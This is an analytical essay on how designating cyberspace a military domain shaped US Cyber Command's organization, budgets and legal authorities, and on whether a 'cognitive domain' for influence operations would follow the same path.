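It is hard to credit the 2010 declaration with creating Cyber Command, because Gates had ordered the command the year before. In October 2010, Lynn told an interviewer that the Pentagon was ready to add cyberspace to its domains now that Cyber Command was in place (CENTCOM 2010). The Cipher Brief's *Cyber Warfare Beyond Domains* comes close to crediting the declaration when it says that Lynn's decision gave the Pentagon the impetus to organize and equip cyber forces. Branch's argument still holds because it rests on internal documents from 2004 to 2008, which used the label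 "domain" before the command existed.

Once officials accept that each domain needs its own organization, they can ask for a separate force and not just a command. The retired admiral James Stavridis urged senators in 2015 to create a small, separate cyber force. Ramsby and Yannakogeorgos (2016), in *A Reality Check on a Cyber Force*, replied that the Air Force had won its independence through the long-range bomber and a world war, and that cyberspace had yet to produce a comparable capability. They thought that calling cyberspace a domain had started the debate over a separate force but had not settled it.

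### Other explanations

The most obvious rival explanation is that foreign hackers kept breaking into government and corporate networks. Lynn called the 2008 flash-drive breach a "wake-up call" (Daniel 2010, *Lynn Outlines Cyber Threats, Defensive Measures*). Branch accepts that the intrusions forced the government to act, but argues that they did not determine how it responded. Officials could have treated many of them as problems for commerce, law enforcement or homeland security.

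This is persuasive for thefts from companies but much less so for the 2008 breach of the military's own networks, since almost any armed force would have responded with a stronger defensive organization. The breach does not explain why the same organization also received an offensive mission, and the label probably mattered more there.

Funding rules that favor new organizations and the turn toward military solutions after September 11, 2001, also encouraged the militarization of cyberspace. Branch replies that officials still needed a convincing case for a new command and that the domain metaphor made a military answer look like common sense. In both cases, Branch argues that the rival cause needed the label to take effect. This may be true, but it makes the theory difficult to refute.

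Branch says less about who had the skills. In 2011 Hayden asked in Strategic Studies Quarterly whether Homeland Security, which was legally responsible for protecting networks outside the military, had the "horses" for the job. Even Lute and McConnell called the NSA a unique national resource. Homeland Security was less than ten years old and was competing with an agency that had been breaking codes for decades, so the military would probably have had a large role whatever anyone called the internet.

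Branch claims only that calling cyberspace a "domain" raised the odds of a military outcome. On this evidence, the label probably made it easier to argue for a joint command and to justify offensive operations. There is much less reason to think that the Pentagon needed the label to create a cyber command.

### Libicki's objection and the replies

Martin Libicki, a RAND Corporation researcher, argued in *Cyberspace Is Not a Warfighting Domain* (2012) that calling cyberspace a "domain" can be persuasive in budget meetings and still mislead the people who plan operations. He mocked the idea that cyberspace had become "the one domain to rule them all".

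The Giddy Minds blog post *misleading cyber metaphors* (2015) quotes passages in which Libicki argues that the practical problem is to produce specific effects in an adversary's systems and prevent them in one's own. He argues that officers who think of cyberspace as a domain focus instead on control, maneuver and superiority, and try to mass forces when they should be studying how a system works. He sees defense as largely engineering and attack as largely reverse engineering, which means taking the target apart to find its weaknesses.

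Libicki also complains that defending the domain puts "the information assurance cart before the mission assurance horse". If a fleet orders its fuel over a network that an enemy might disable, an officer assigned to defend the domain would guard the network, whereas an engineer might first ask whether the ships could get fuel without it.

The label affects staffing too. Other parts of the military typically have more than four enlisted people for every officer, which suits work that commanders can break into routines. Libicki doubts that cyber operations can be broken down this way, and would rather decide which skills the work needs and recruit for them. *Cyberwars Should Not Be Defined in Military Terms, Experts Warn* (Beidel, 2011) reports that Libicki also questioned, at an Air Force Association conference, whether anyone can dominate cyberspace when "you have your cyberspace and they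 have their cyberspace".

Denning (2015), in *Rethinking the Cyber Domain and Deterrence*, disputes the common claim that cyberspace is too artificial and too changeable to resemble the older domains. The maritime domain also depends on human inventions, since it would not exist without boats. Networks are also hard to change in practice. In May 2014, more than 96 percent of the traffic reaching Google's servers still used the older version of the internet's addressing system, years after engineers had introduced its replacement.

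This is a good reply to anyone who thinks cyberspace is unique, but it doesn't answer Libicki's main complaint, because something can be man-made and slow to change and still be a bad place for maneuver. Denning also points out that nobody writes about "land deterrence" or "sea deterrence", and advises strategists to consider particular kinds of cyber weapons instead. That is fairly close to Libicki's view that planning for the whole domain is a mistake.

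The Cipher Brief gives a more practical defense: the designation gave the Pentagon "useful incentives for organizing" and, above all, for funding. The essay also describes the designation's drawbacks. Ordinary units often did not know what cyber capabilities existed and had little power to protect their own digital equipment. Army and special operations leaders complained that they could often get permission for a physical attack more easily than for a less damaging cyber attack. The essay still advises against renaming anything.

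Libicki's objection and this defense are therefore compatible. Good arguments that cyberspace was a poor fit for the word "domain" did not stop the Pentagon from entrenching the label, so equally good arguments against a cognitive domain may not stop that one either. The word also spread beyond the Pentagon. In an essay for Hurst Publishers, Rid describes a meeting in early 2012 at which a senior lawyer for the International Committee of the Red Cross wondered whether the laws of war needed adapting to the "fifth domain".

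### Would "cognitive domain" work the same way?

The phrase "cognitive domain" invites the same reasoning. If the mind is a domain, an enemy can enter it, and a military can gain or lose ground there. NATO's planners already write about "cognitive superiority". An officer could easily adapt Nakasone's comparison with ships that leave port and say that psychological operations units should not sit at home waiting for hostile messages. The Small Wars Journal essay that compared messaging with air patrols over the Baltic comes close to making this argument.

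The best reason for doubt is the "information domain" of 2000, which lasted only about five years. Branch thinks "cyberspace" did better partly because it named a place to operate. Cyber forces worked in or through it, while planners defined information operations by their purpose of influencing an adversary's decisions.

The term "cognitive warfare" is no clearer than "information" was about which part is new. Its advocates define it by an effect on thinking, and the tools range from leaflets to drugs. "Cognitive" can refer to a brain, a judgment, a belief or the morale of a whole city. By Branch's reasoning, the cognitive should be harder to establish as a domain than "cyberspace" was.

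"Cyberspace" also had the advantage of having little settled meaning. The novelist William Gibson, who coined it, called it "evocative and essentially meaningless", and by the early 2000s it was fading from popular and academic use just as the military adopted it. Psychologists, doctors and teachers, however, use "cognitive" every day and will not readily let officers decide what it means.

Other proposed domains have failed as well. American planners dropped their "human" domains in 2009. Some officials proposed the electromagnetic spectrum, the range of radio, infrared and other waves that militaries use to communicate and detect one another. The Pentagon answered that the spectrum is "inseparable from the domains established in joint doctrine", according to the Air Force officer Michael Kreuzer in The Strategy Bridge's *Cyberspace is an Analogy, Not a Domain*. Kreuzer likewise classes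 cognition as a "layer" running through every physical domain. Cyberspace became a domain despite the same objection, but it had the support of a badly shaken Pentagon after 2008. Cognition would probably need a comparable shock, perhaps an election or a military defeat that officials could plausibly blame on manipulation.

### Which civilian bodies would lose ground

A health or education ministry faced with the term "cognitive domain" would probably reply that minds are civilian, as Lute and McConnell said of cyberspace. The military could answer both arguments by pointing out that the sea is civilian too. How much an institution lost would depend on its work and on whether it had its own vocabulary.

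Election agencies look the most exposed. They protect voting systems and tell the public how and when to vote, which is slow work with little to show when it succeeds. A military command can offer to go after the foreign group behind a false story. If officials call the story an incursion into a domain, disrupting its source sounds like defense and correcting the story sounds like cleanup. American officials chose between these approaches in 2018 without any cognitive domain, so the word would strengthen an existing argument.

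Media regulators ask who owns a broadcaster, what its license requires and which speech the law protects. Those questions lose urgency when a commander describes the broadcast as an attack. The effect would vary a great deal by country, because American regulators have little power over online speech to lose, while European regulators have more authority that defense ministries could encroach on.

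Schools are in a different position because a military would want their help. Teaching children to check a source is close to what some writers on cognitive warfare call cognitive defense, and education officials might welcome the money. But defense planners could then decide which falsehoods deserve attention, and would probably choose foreign propaganda over, say, fraudulent advertising. Results would also take years to appear, which would make it harder for schools to compete with operations that a commander can report on next month.

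Health agencies have the best defense because they already describe harmful rumors in language borrowed from the study of disease. They can talk about exposure, vulnerability and trust without mentioning an enemy. They also have a practical reason to keep the military away, since patients who suspect that a vaccination campaign serves a military purpose may refuse the vaccine.

None of these bodies could speak for the others. In 2011 two officials could answer the Pentagon on behalf of a single department with legal responsibility for civilian networks. No department has comparable responsibility for minds, and in the United States, states and localities run most schools and elections. The civilian side would therefore be easier to outmaneuver than it was over cyberspace.

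On the other hand, the military has no equivalent of the NSA for minds. Psychologists, advertisers, pollsters and technology companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so a command could not claim a near-monopoly on skill as the cyber planners could. People may also be more protective of their own thoughts than they were of government networks. Most democracies still rely on the police, not the military, to deal with their own citizens, even on land, where armies have operated longest. Civilian agencies could use that precedent more effectively than a comparison with libraries.

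Civilian agencies might also adopt the vocabulary. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, led by elected officials with several federal agencies taking part, used language that Branch found close to the Pentagon's. A health department that needs money could describe a rumor as an attack in the cognitive domain, and would then find it harder to explain why the military should stay out.

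## Commands, staff and budgets after the designation

The United States took most of the 2010s to build its cyber force. About 60 percent of the Pentagon's current cyberspace budget request is for securing its own systems, and it would have needed much of that money even if it had never called cyberspace a domain. Other activities, from special operations to drones, have gained commands or the promise of one without being called domains. Cognitive warfare could get an organization in the same way.

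### From two task forces to a combatant command

In 2004, the year the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld split the military's computer network task force into one unit that defended networks and another that planned attacks. Cyber Command merged the two in May 2010, so it started with people who already had cyber jobs. It answered to Strategic Command, one of the combatant commands that run American military operations, and was not yet a full combatant command itself. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps had begun setting up their own cyber headquarters in 2009 to work with it.

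The Pentagon authorized the Cyber Mission Force, U.S. Cyber Command's operational arm, in 2012. According to the command, the original plan was for 133 teams with almost 6,200 military and civilian staff. Some teams would block attacks on the country, others would support commanders in regions such as the Middle East, and others would protect military networks. By 2016 all the teams could carry out their basic missions. In 2018 the force reached what the Pentagon considered full capability with about 5,000 people, roughly a fifth fewer than planned.

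Cyber Command became a full combatant command in May 2018, eight years after it opened and fourteen years after the Joint Chiefs' strategy. By then it had thousands of staff and had to deal with foreign election interference, so the designation of cyberspace as a domain can explain little about the timing.

Each head of Cyber Command has also led the NSA, an arrangement known as the "dual hat". It gave the new command access to an established agency's skills. In 2018 the two formed a "Russia Small Group" to help defend that year's midterm elections, and a larger joint group worked on the 2020 election. The headquarters that Cyber Command added in 2015 to oversee and defend the Pentagon's networks likewise shared its chief with the Defense Information Systems Agency, which already had technical responsibility for those networks.

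A drawback of the dual hat is that one person has to weigh the NSA's need for secrecy against Cyber Command's aim of disrupting a network. The arrangement was a convenient way to start the command, but it became difficult to undo in 2016, when Congress barred the Pentagon from separating the jobs until its leaders certify that a split would not endanger Cyber Command's effectiveness.

### Reform and the campaign for a separate service

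Cyber Command gets its people from the military services, which each recruit and train cyber specialists and assign them to the command's teams. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton* (2026), the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy told a House committee that this system had made it hard to recruit suitable people, train them quickly and keep them when private companies offered more.

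In the fall of 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth approved a reform called Cybercom 2.0. In August 2026 he presented it as the command's largest transformation in more than 16 years, according to *Hegseth's Cybercom 2.0* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI. The reform focuses on deeper specialization and teams assembled for particular missions rather than on a much larger force. Sutton told the House committee that the reform's principles would apply "irrespective of which organizational model ultimately emerges", which leaves room for a separate service.

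Two Washington think tanks, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, published a plan for a separate Cyber Force in June 2026. *Creating a separate Cyber Force would require $10 billion* (Stassis, 2026) reported that the force would need about 6,000 civilians and a minimum of 20,000 troops on active duty, backed by between 3,500 and 5,000 members of the National Guard. Its initial budget would be $10 billion to $11 billion, but that money already goes to the existing services and other cyber programs. The plan would staff the force with commissioned and warrant officers and no enlisted ranks, as the U.S. Public Health Service does. That would partly meet Libicki's objection to the military's usual staffing.

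Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed placing a Cyber Force under the Army, much as the Space Force belongs to the Department of the Air Force. The amendment narrowly failed in committee (Novelly 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*). A month later, Lonergan and Montgomery (2026), in *The US military is not organized for cyber war*, complained that people were treating the proposal as a verdict on Cyber Command's performance. They have a point, because the services can send too few people even to a command that performs well.

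Lawmakers have discussed a Cyber Force for more than a decade. Cyberspace has been listed as a domain for 22 years and still has no service of its own.

### What the Pentagon spends on cyberspace

The Pentagon publishes an annual total for "cyberspace activities", which includes classified programs. The Department of Defense's *President's Budget (PB) 2024 Budget Request* (2023) gives the first three figures below. The figures for 2025 and 2026 come from the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Department of Defense Cyber Budget Request* (2025), and the last figure comes from MeriTalk, which covers government technology. The American fiscal year starts the previous October.

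| Fiscal year | Cyberspace activities | Type of figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $10.7 billion | Actual |
| 2023 | $11.7 billion | Enacted |
| 2024 | $13.5 billion | Requested |
| 2025 | $14.5 billion | Requested |
| 2026 | $15.1 billion | Requested |
| 2027 | $20.5 billion | Requested |

The figures are not adjusted for inflation, and Congress can change a request. Because the series starts in 2022, it also can't show whether spending jumped after the Joint Chiefs' 2004 strategy or the opening of Cyber Command in 2010.

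The Pentagon requests more money for protecting systems than for cyberspace operations. Its 2026 request included $9.1 billion for cybersecurity, which covers encryption, weapons systems, supplier security and redesigning networks on the assumption that intruders are already inside. It also included $5.4 billion for cyberspace operations and $612 million for research. The 2027 request included $12.1 billion for cybersecurity, $7.7 billion for operations and $633 million for research. Cybersecurity made up about 60 percent of the total in both years.

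The operations money pays for training, defensive operations and "hunt forward" missions, in which American teams search for intruders on partner countries' networks, as well as for attacks. The published breakdown does not separate offense from defense within that total, so the share going to offensive work must be below 38 percent but could be much lower.

Cyber Command's share of the operations money would rise from $2.6 billion to $4.1 billion. In 2026 its share included $314 million for its headquarters and $1.3 billion for the Cyber Mission Force. At a House hearing on the 2027 request, Representative Pat Fallon still asked why the request did not do more to support Cybercom 2.0. Sutton answered that the plan was to make people more skilled, which would matter more than adding people.

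The command's request for AI grew much faster, from $5 million in fiscal 2026 to $138 million in 2027. Breaking Defense's *CYBERCOM requests 2,660 percent increase in AI for cyber operations* (2026) reports that the money would go toward processing intelligence, choosing targets and planning missions faster, analyzing malicious code and giving staff access to large language models. It does not list persuading foreign audiences as a purpose.

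The percentage is so large mainly because the first year's figure was only $5 million. The command took that money from its existing operations and maintenance budget, MeriTalk reported. The $138 million is about 3 percent of the command's 2027 request, and the command expects the program to shrink to $50 million in 2029 and $47 million in 2030, though projections that far ahead often change. The defense policy law for fiscal 2023 required Cyber Command to write a five-year AI plan, and that requirement explains the new program better than any domain label does.

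### Why published totals differ

MeriTalk reported another total for the 2027 cyber request, $11.3 billion, from the first budget documents, before the Pentagon released its detailed justification. That total included about $2.1 billion for Cyber Command, half the later figure for the command.

The totals probably differ partly because they include different things. The $2.1 billion includes only $304 million for operations and maintenance, close to the cost of the headquarters alone in the 2026 request, so the running costs of the Cyber Mission Force may be elsewhere in the budget. The total for cyberspace activities covers much routine security work that a narrower count could leave out, and the details of many programs are classified.

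Budget totals can also overstate cyber spending, because the Pentagon reports cyberspace activities together with ordinary information technology, such as data centers and payroll systems. For fiscal 2024 the combined request was $58.5 billion, more than four times the cyber part. Some differences between figures are mistakes. Stassis reported that Cyber Command would get $4.1 billion of the $7.7 billion for operations and that other organizations would get "the remaining $4.6 billion", which should be $3.6 billion.

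The Pentagon, which has also gone by the name Department of War since September 2025, wants $350 billion in mandatory funding for 2027, according to the Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026). This would add to $1,100 billion in discretionary money, which Congress approves every year in appropriations bills. The mandatory funding would come from a separate budget bill outside that annual process.

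A program that relies on the separate bill has much less secure funding. The president's Golden Dome missile defense system, for example, would get all but about $400 million of its $17.5 billion from that bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* warns that the military's priorities need steady annual increases and can't be met "by one-time infusions of cash alone". If much of the increase in the cyber request is mandatory money, the $20.5 billion could be a peak.

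### Did the label bring the money?

Johnson Freese, a Naval War College professor who opposed the creation of Cyber Command, argued in *Domains, Budgets and Bureaucracies* (2014) that once officials classify something as a new domain, it gets its own bureaucracy and budget, and bureaucratic and budgetary interests then shape strategy. Johnson Freese claimed that in 2014 programs could get funding just by adding "cyber" to their names.

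The budget figures support only part of this. Most of the money protects networks that the Pentagon has to use every day, and any organization with millions of computers would have to pay for that. Funding for cyberspace activities would rise by 36 percent in 2027 over the previous request, less than the 44 percent rise in the whole defense budget. The designation could have had more influence on the money for operations, since that pays for a mission the military might have left to intelligence agencies.

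Comparing other activities helps because the label and the organization do not always come together.

| Activity | Official domain? | Combatant command | Separate service |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Space** | Yes, listed by 2000 | 1985–2002, and again since 2019 | Since 2019 |
| **Cyberspace** | Yes, listed in 2004 | Since 2018; a subordinate command from 2010 | No |
| **Electromagnetic spectrum** | Proposed in 2015, not adopted | No | No |
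| **Nuclear weapons** | No | Strategic Command, since 1992 | No |
| **Special operations** | No | Since 1987 | No |
| **Drones and robots** | No | Planned for 2027 | No |

Space is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that designating a domain leads to a new command. The Pentagon created the first Space Command in 1985, before the Joint Chiefs listed space as a domain, and closed it in 2002, after they had done so. Strategic Command then handled its duties until 2019.

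The domain label may matter more for getting a separate service. Every American service except the Marine Corps has a matching domain, and the activities in the table that never became domains have no service. There are few cases, but the link is plausible because a service's main job is to organize, train and equip, which is what the Pentagon says a domain is for. Cyber specialists would also recognize a complaint from space officers, who worked in what Johnson Freese described as an organization run by pilots.

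A domain with its own military service may attract more money than one without. The 2027 request would give the U.S. Space Force $71.1 billion, up from about $40 billion the year before. In percentage terms, that increase is roughly twice the one for cyberspace. But satellites and missile defense are expensive, and at least $11.7 billion of the Space Force's total depends on the separate budget bill. A single request isn't enough to determine how much the service's independence contributed.

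Officials working on the electromagnetic spectrum appear to have wanted the domain label because they had seen what happened to cyberspace. In 2015 the trade press reported that the Pentagon was drafting a policy to make the spectrum a sixth domain, which could bring money and attention to a field with chronic shortages. TaoSecurity's blog post on the news, *Domain Creep?*, raised the concern that officials were creating a domain to fix a bureaucratic problem. The Pentagon did not adopt the idea, and the spectrum did not get a command or a service.

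The electromagnetic spectrum won neither a designation nor a command, which fits the theory that the label matters. But responsibility for the spectrum was split between electronic warfare units and the people who manage radio frequencies. A field without a united group of supporters would struggle to win either, so the lack of a designation need not have caused the lack of a command.

The label may also matter less once an organization exists. Sutton told the House committee that cyber was "no longer a separate operational domain" but the connective tissue of warfare in all domains, and nobody took this as a reason to close Cyber Command. Sutton was probably making a point about working with other forces, though, since Sutton repeatedly used the phrase "cyber domain" in the same testimony.

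### A new command without a domain

In the latest example, Hegseth announced plans on September 30, 2026, for an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the military's use of drones and robots. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, according to *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026). Most of the existing eleven cover regions or functions, and only Space Command and Cyber Command correspond to a domain.

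*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that sets October 1, 2027, as the date for the command to start operating. Under the memo, the Pentagon would choose a commander by January 7. Officials would direct the services on robotics career fields by December 4 and consult Congress by the end of the month about giving the command "service-like authorities", such as its own powers to buy equipment.

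Cyber Command came about six years after the 2004 strategy, while the planners of the new command have given themselves one year from the announcement. They may miss that deadline, because a new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", which could give the planners much of what they want, though less permanently.

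Supporters of the command could point to cheap drones and to Pentagon drone programs scattered across the services, so they did not have to show that autonomy is a domain. A defense secretary with a visible military problem can evidently create a command without designating a new domain.

### Who would run cognitive warfare?

The US military already has people who could staff a cognitive warfare command. The Army has most of the country's PSYOP soldiers, in active-duty special operations groups and in reserve units. The Marine Corps has information groups that support its main combat formations. In October 2019 the Air Force merged its cyber headquarters with another organization to form the Sixteenth Air Force, which also handles information warfare. None of these organizations has overall responsibility for influencing how adversaries think.

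Special Operations Command is the obvious choice to run persuasion because it has its own budget and ties to the Army's PSYOP soldiers. Cyber Command has a claim to counter-influence. Its official history lists adversaries' attempts to disrupt American "social cohesion and democratic processes" among the threats it deals with, and the force it created in 2014 for national missions has orders to disrupt "malign influence actors" as well as hackers.

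Giving Cyber Command the whole mission would probably work badly, though it would be easy to justify because so much foreign propaganda travels over networks. Disabling a server takes different skills from working out why people in a particular town distrust their government, and officers whose careers depend on network operations would tend to choose problems they can solve on a network.

There appears to be no public budget line named cognitive warfare, although the Strategic Capabilities Office has begun its initiative. The cyber total may already include some related money, since the Congressional Research Service says it can cover information operations, so early growth might not appear in any published figure. When a line does appear, some of the growth it shows may be old PSYOP money under a new name, as with Cyber Command's first $5 million for AI.

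Even if the organization grows, its budget is unlikely to follow the cyber pattern. The Pentagon's largest cyber expense is securing its own equipment, and defending minds involves no similar expense. Training soldiers to recognize manipulation is cheap compared with replacing encryption across the armed forces. This forecast would change if a government made the military responsible for protecting the public from foreign influence, because the military would then have to protect hundreds of millions of people instead of a few million.

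The history of Cyber Command suggests that a merger of existing units may come before minds are designated a domain. Cyber Command combined two existing task forces and began under another headquarters, so a cognitive command might start as a joint task force under Special Operations Command that takes in PSYOP and information units. A stronger sign would be the services setting up headquarters to supply it, as they did for Cyber Command in 2009 and will do for autonomous warfare, according to Myers and Tucker (2026), in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*.

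PSYOP officers would have a reason to defend the command if they could reach senior rank without leaving their specialty, and a target number of teams, like the 133 cyber teams planned in 2012, would give them something to ask Congress to fund. A request for service-like authorities would suggest that planners expected the command to last. If the Pentagon instead appoints a coordinator and leaves the units where they are, cognitive warfare will look more like electromagnetic spectrum operations, which were widely considered important but had no one with the power to organize them.

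## Legal authority and the move to standing offensive operations

Cyber Command had people and money in its first eight years, but outside a war it usually needed other departments to agree before it disrupted a foreign network, and sometimes it needed the president's approval. In August 2018 the president and Congress removed much of that obstacle. Sixteen months later, Congress gave secret military operations in the information environment, including attempts to influence foreign opinion, the same legal status as secret cyber operations. At the time, the Pentagon did not list information or minds as warfighting domains.

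### The rules before 2018

President Barack Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20 (PPD-20), *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*, in October 2012, and the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked it the following year. The directive left spying on foreign networks largely under existing rules and dealt mainly with "cyber effects", which meant manipulating, disrupting or destroying someone else's computers or the data on them.

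The president had to approve any operation likely to have "significant consequences", such as loss of life, major property damage, retaliation against the United States, or serious harm to its economy or foreign policy. Officials also needed the consent of any country where they expected effects, or whose territory hosted the machines they used. They did not need consent for a military action the president had approved, in self-defense, or if the president made an exception.

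Unresolved policy questions went to a working group run by the National Security Council staff, then to committees of increasingly senior officials. These officials had to consider the risk of retaliation, the effect on American companies' networks, and whether an operation might establish "unwelcome norms of international behavior".

In PPD-20, Obama told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to identify foreign systems that the United States should be able to attack, and he allowed commanders to use cyber attacks in military campaigns that the president had already approved. Its restrictions mostly affected operations in peacetime.

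The directive did not cover the writing of content for influence campaigns, military deception or military information support operations. If a unit had broken into a foreign broadcaster to plant a false story, the directive's rules would have applied to the break-in but not to the story. The directive also defined cyberspace as a network of infrastructure and did not call it a domain. Eight years after the Joint Chiefs listed cyberspace as a domain, the designation had not freed the military to operate there as it chose.

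### What changed in 2018

John Bolton, who became national security adviser in April 2018, complained in a memoir that cyber operations had been "frozen solid", according to CyberScoop's *Biden set to approve expansive authorities for Pentagon*. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, blamed the State Department for taking too long to agree to operations. The department thought military planners paid too little attention to diplomacy, human rights and the private companies whose equipment their operations passed through.

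In August 2018 President Trump replaced PPD-20 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (NSPM-13), which remains classified. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, said in 2020 that it allowed the president to delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defense secretary for time-sensitive operations. Officials told The Washington Post (quoted in PJ Media, 2018) that the military could now skip the lengthy approval process for operations that did not amount to a "use of force" and would not kill people, destroy property or do serious economic damage.

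If that description is complete, the new threshold for presidential approval is higher. Under PPD-20, an operation likely to provoke retaliation or a serious diplomatic quarrel needed the president's approval even if it destroyed nothing, but the officials mentioned neither risk. Outsiders can't check the text, and MeriTalk reported that Congress couldn't either for more than a year.

The same month, Congress changed the rules on covert action in the defense policy law for fiscal 2019. American law defines covert action as government activity meant to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must sign a written finding that a covert action is necessary, and the intelligence committees normally learn of it before it begins. The law exempts "traditional military activities". When Congress wrote that exemption in 1991, it had in mind operations connected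 to a war under way or expected. Secretly disabling a server in a country at peace with the United States did not clearly qualify.

Section 1632 of the U.S. Congress' *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018) settled the legal status of clandestine military operations in cyberspace. Under the U.S. Code's *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, such an operation now "shall be considered a traditional military activity". Congress also affirmed that the military could conduct such operations where no fighting was taking place, for purposes that include deterrence and information operations. The 2015 version of the law had dealt with operations "in response to" malicious activity by a foreign power, but the 2018 version made responding to such activity only one example of defending the country.

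Section 1642 of the same act approved in advance proportional operations against cyber campaigns by four countries it named, Russia, China, North Korea and Iran. Lawfare asked whether this amounted to a miniature authorization for the use of force. The campaigns it covers include attempts to influence American elections, so the law already applied to some efforts to sway public opinion.

### What Congress still hears

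Classifying an operation as a traditional military activity removes the need for a presidential finding and for notice to the intelligence committees. The armed services committees still oversee these activities, however secret they are, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*.

The Pentagon has to notify the armed services and appropriations committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive cyber operation, under the U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military cyber operations*. Sensitive operations include those with a medium or high chance of collateral effects, political retaliation or unintended detection, under the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces*. A similar 48-hour rule applies when the military uses a cyber capability as a weapon. The defense secretary also has to brief the committees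 every quarter on military cyber operations.

Congress created the 48-hour rule in December 2017, before it loosened the rules on secrecy, and widened it in 2019. But lawmakers learn of an operation in secret, after it happens, and the Pentagon makes the estimates that determine whether an operation counts as sensitive. These operations also don't require the president to take responsibility in writing, as a covert action does.

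### Persistent engagement

Earlier in 2018, Cyber Command had set out persistent engagement, its approach of operating continuously in foreign networks. Its planners reasoned that the threat of retaliation might prevent a devastating attack but did little to stop the constant theft and interference that fell short of one. They expected constant pressure to force adversaries to spend time and effort on their own security. The Pentagon justifies these operations as "defend forward", meaning that they try to stop an attack at its source, though the owner of a foreign server would probably find them hard to tell from an attack.

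Russia's interference in the 2016 election, a White House that wanted fewer restrictions, and the completion of the Cyber Mission Force explain the timing of this change better than the 2004 designation does, since cyberspace had also been a domain throughout the PPD-20 years. CyberScoop reported that lawmakers had been asking the government to go on the offensive. The designation may have helped indirectly, by making it easier to create a command that would later ask for these powers.

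### Has it reduced hostile activity?

Defenders of the 2018 changes often cite Cyber Command's disruption of the Internet Research Agency's internet access around that November's midterm elections. The agency was the St. Petersburg "troll farm" whose employees had posed as Americans online during the 2016 campaign. The operation took place within three months of NSPM-13 and showed that Cyber Command could carry out a disruption inside Russia in peacetime. Trump confirmed the operation in a 2020 interview.

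The disruption does not seem to have lasted. By 2020 people linked to the same organization were running Peace Data, a fake news site that recruited real American freelancers. Officials have not published evidence that the 2018 outage changed what voters saw. The outage may have mattered more because it warned the trolls or made them worry about their own security, but either effect would be hard to observe from outside.

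Much of the defenders' other evidence concerns speed. In CyberScoop's *PPD-20 successor has yielded ‘operational success,’ Federal CISO says*, the White House official Grant Schneider said the new process was much quicker and put decisions in the right hands. During the 2022 debate over whether to revise NSPM-13, a source told CyberScoop that Cyber Command had scored "a bunch of good wins" against Russian operations in Ukraine. That claim needs some caution because the military's supporters were using those successes to argue that it should keep its powers. Cyber Command plausibly blunted some Russian attacks, but Ukrainian defenders and technology companies were working against the same attackers.

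Critics point to what Russian and Chinese hackers achieved in the same years. In 2020 Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into several federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates from the software company SolarWinds. A private security company discovered the intrusion. In 2024 American agencies reported that a Chinese group known as Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of some critical infrastructure operators for at least five years, apparently preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. That year, officials also learned that another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, had broken into major American telephone companies.

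SolarWinds is the weaker example because it was espionage, which persistent engagement was never likely to stop altogether, and because the hackers used servers inside the United States, where Cyber Command does not normally operate. Volt Typhoon is a stronger example because the group spent years preparing for possible attacks on civilian services, the kind of activity defending forward was meant to catch early.

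Measuring the policy's effect requires knowing how many intrusions would have happened without it. Public counts are of little help because they include only detected intrusions and rise when defenders look harder. The evidence supports only the conclusion that Cyber Command has disrupted particular operations but did not prevent some of the most serious campaigns of the period. It is not known whether those campaigns would have been worse or more numerous without persistent engagement.

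### American policy by late 2026

Washington has not gone back to the old rules, despite uncertainty about the results. The Biden administration reviewed NSPM-13 in 2022, and the Pentagon kept most of its powers. The State Department won some concessions. The White House would receive details of planned operations well in advance, and agencies would have a formal way to raise objections.

The second Trump administration went further in its March 2026 cyber strategy, promising to use the "full suite" of defensive and offensive operations to "raise the costs" of aggression (*Trump calls for more aggressive responses to cyberattacks in long-awaited cyber strategy*, 2026). The strategy did not mention China or Russia by name. By early September the Pentagon was preparing its own cyber strategy, and officials had previewed an emphasis on offense, AI and closer ties with industry (DiMolfetta, *Pentagon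 cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, 2026).

The government has also begun to bring in private companies. *White House Unveils Program to Authorize Private-Sector Cyber Surveillance and Disruption Operations* (Chertoff, 2026) examines a presidential memorandum of August 12 that directs officials to create the program. Vetted companies will be able to disrupt foreign criminal groups but not hackers working for a state, according to The Next Web's *Private US companies can now run cyber operations abroad*. One critic warned that participants traveling overseas could be treated as combatants out of uniform. Companies need written government approval before causing effects on a target's systems. *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime* compares this process to NSPM-13.

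Permission is no longer the main limit on military cyber operations. *Pentagon cyber chief* (Otto, 2026) reports that Sutton, the Pentagon's cyber policy chief, said in September 2026 that requests for cyber operations far exceeded what the forces could carry out. Commanders had learned to ask for a tool that they could rarely get approved a decade earlier. If influence operations followed the same course, demand from regional commanders could become a reason to expand them, even if no one had shown that they worked.

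### The same legal category for influence

Congress had already provided the legal basis for such operations. Section 1631 of the fiscal 2020 defense act, which became law in December 2019, extended the cyberspace exemption to the information environment. Under the U.S. Code, any clandestine operation there "shall be considered a traditional military activity", wording that matches the cyber provision almost exactly. Lawfare wrote at the time that Congress was following the "same script" it had used for Cyber Command.

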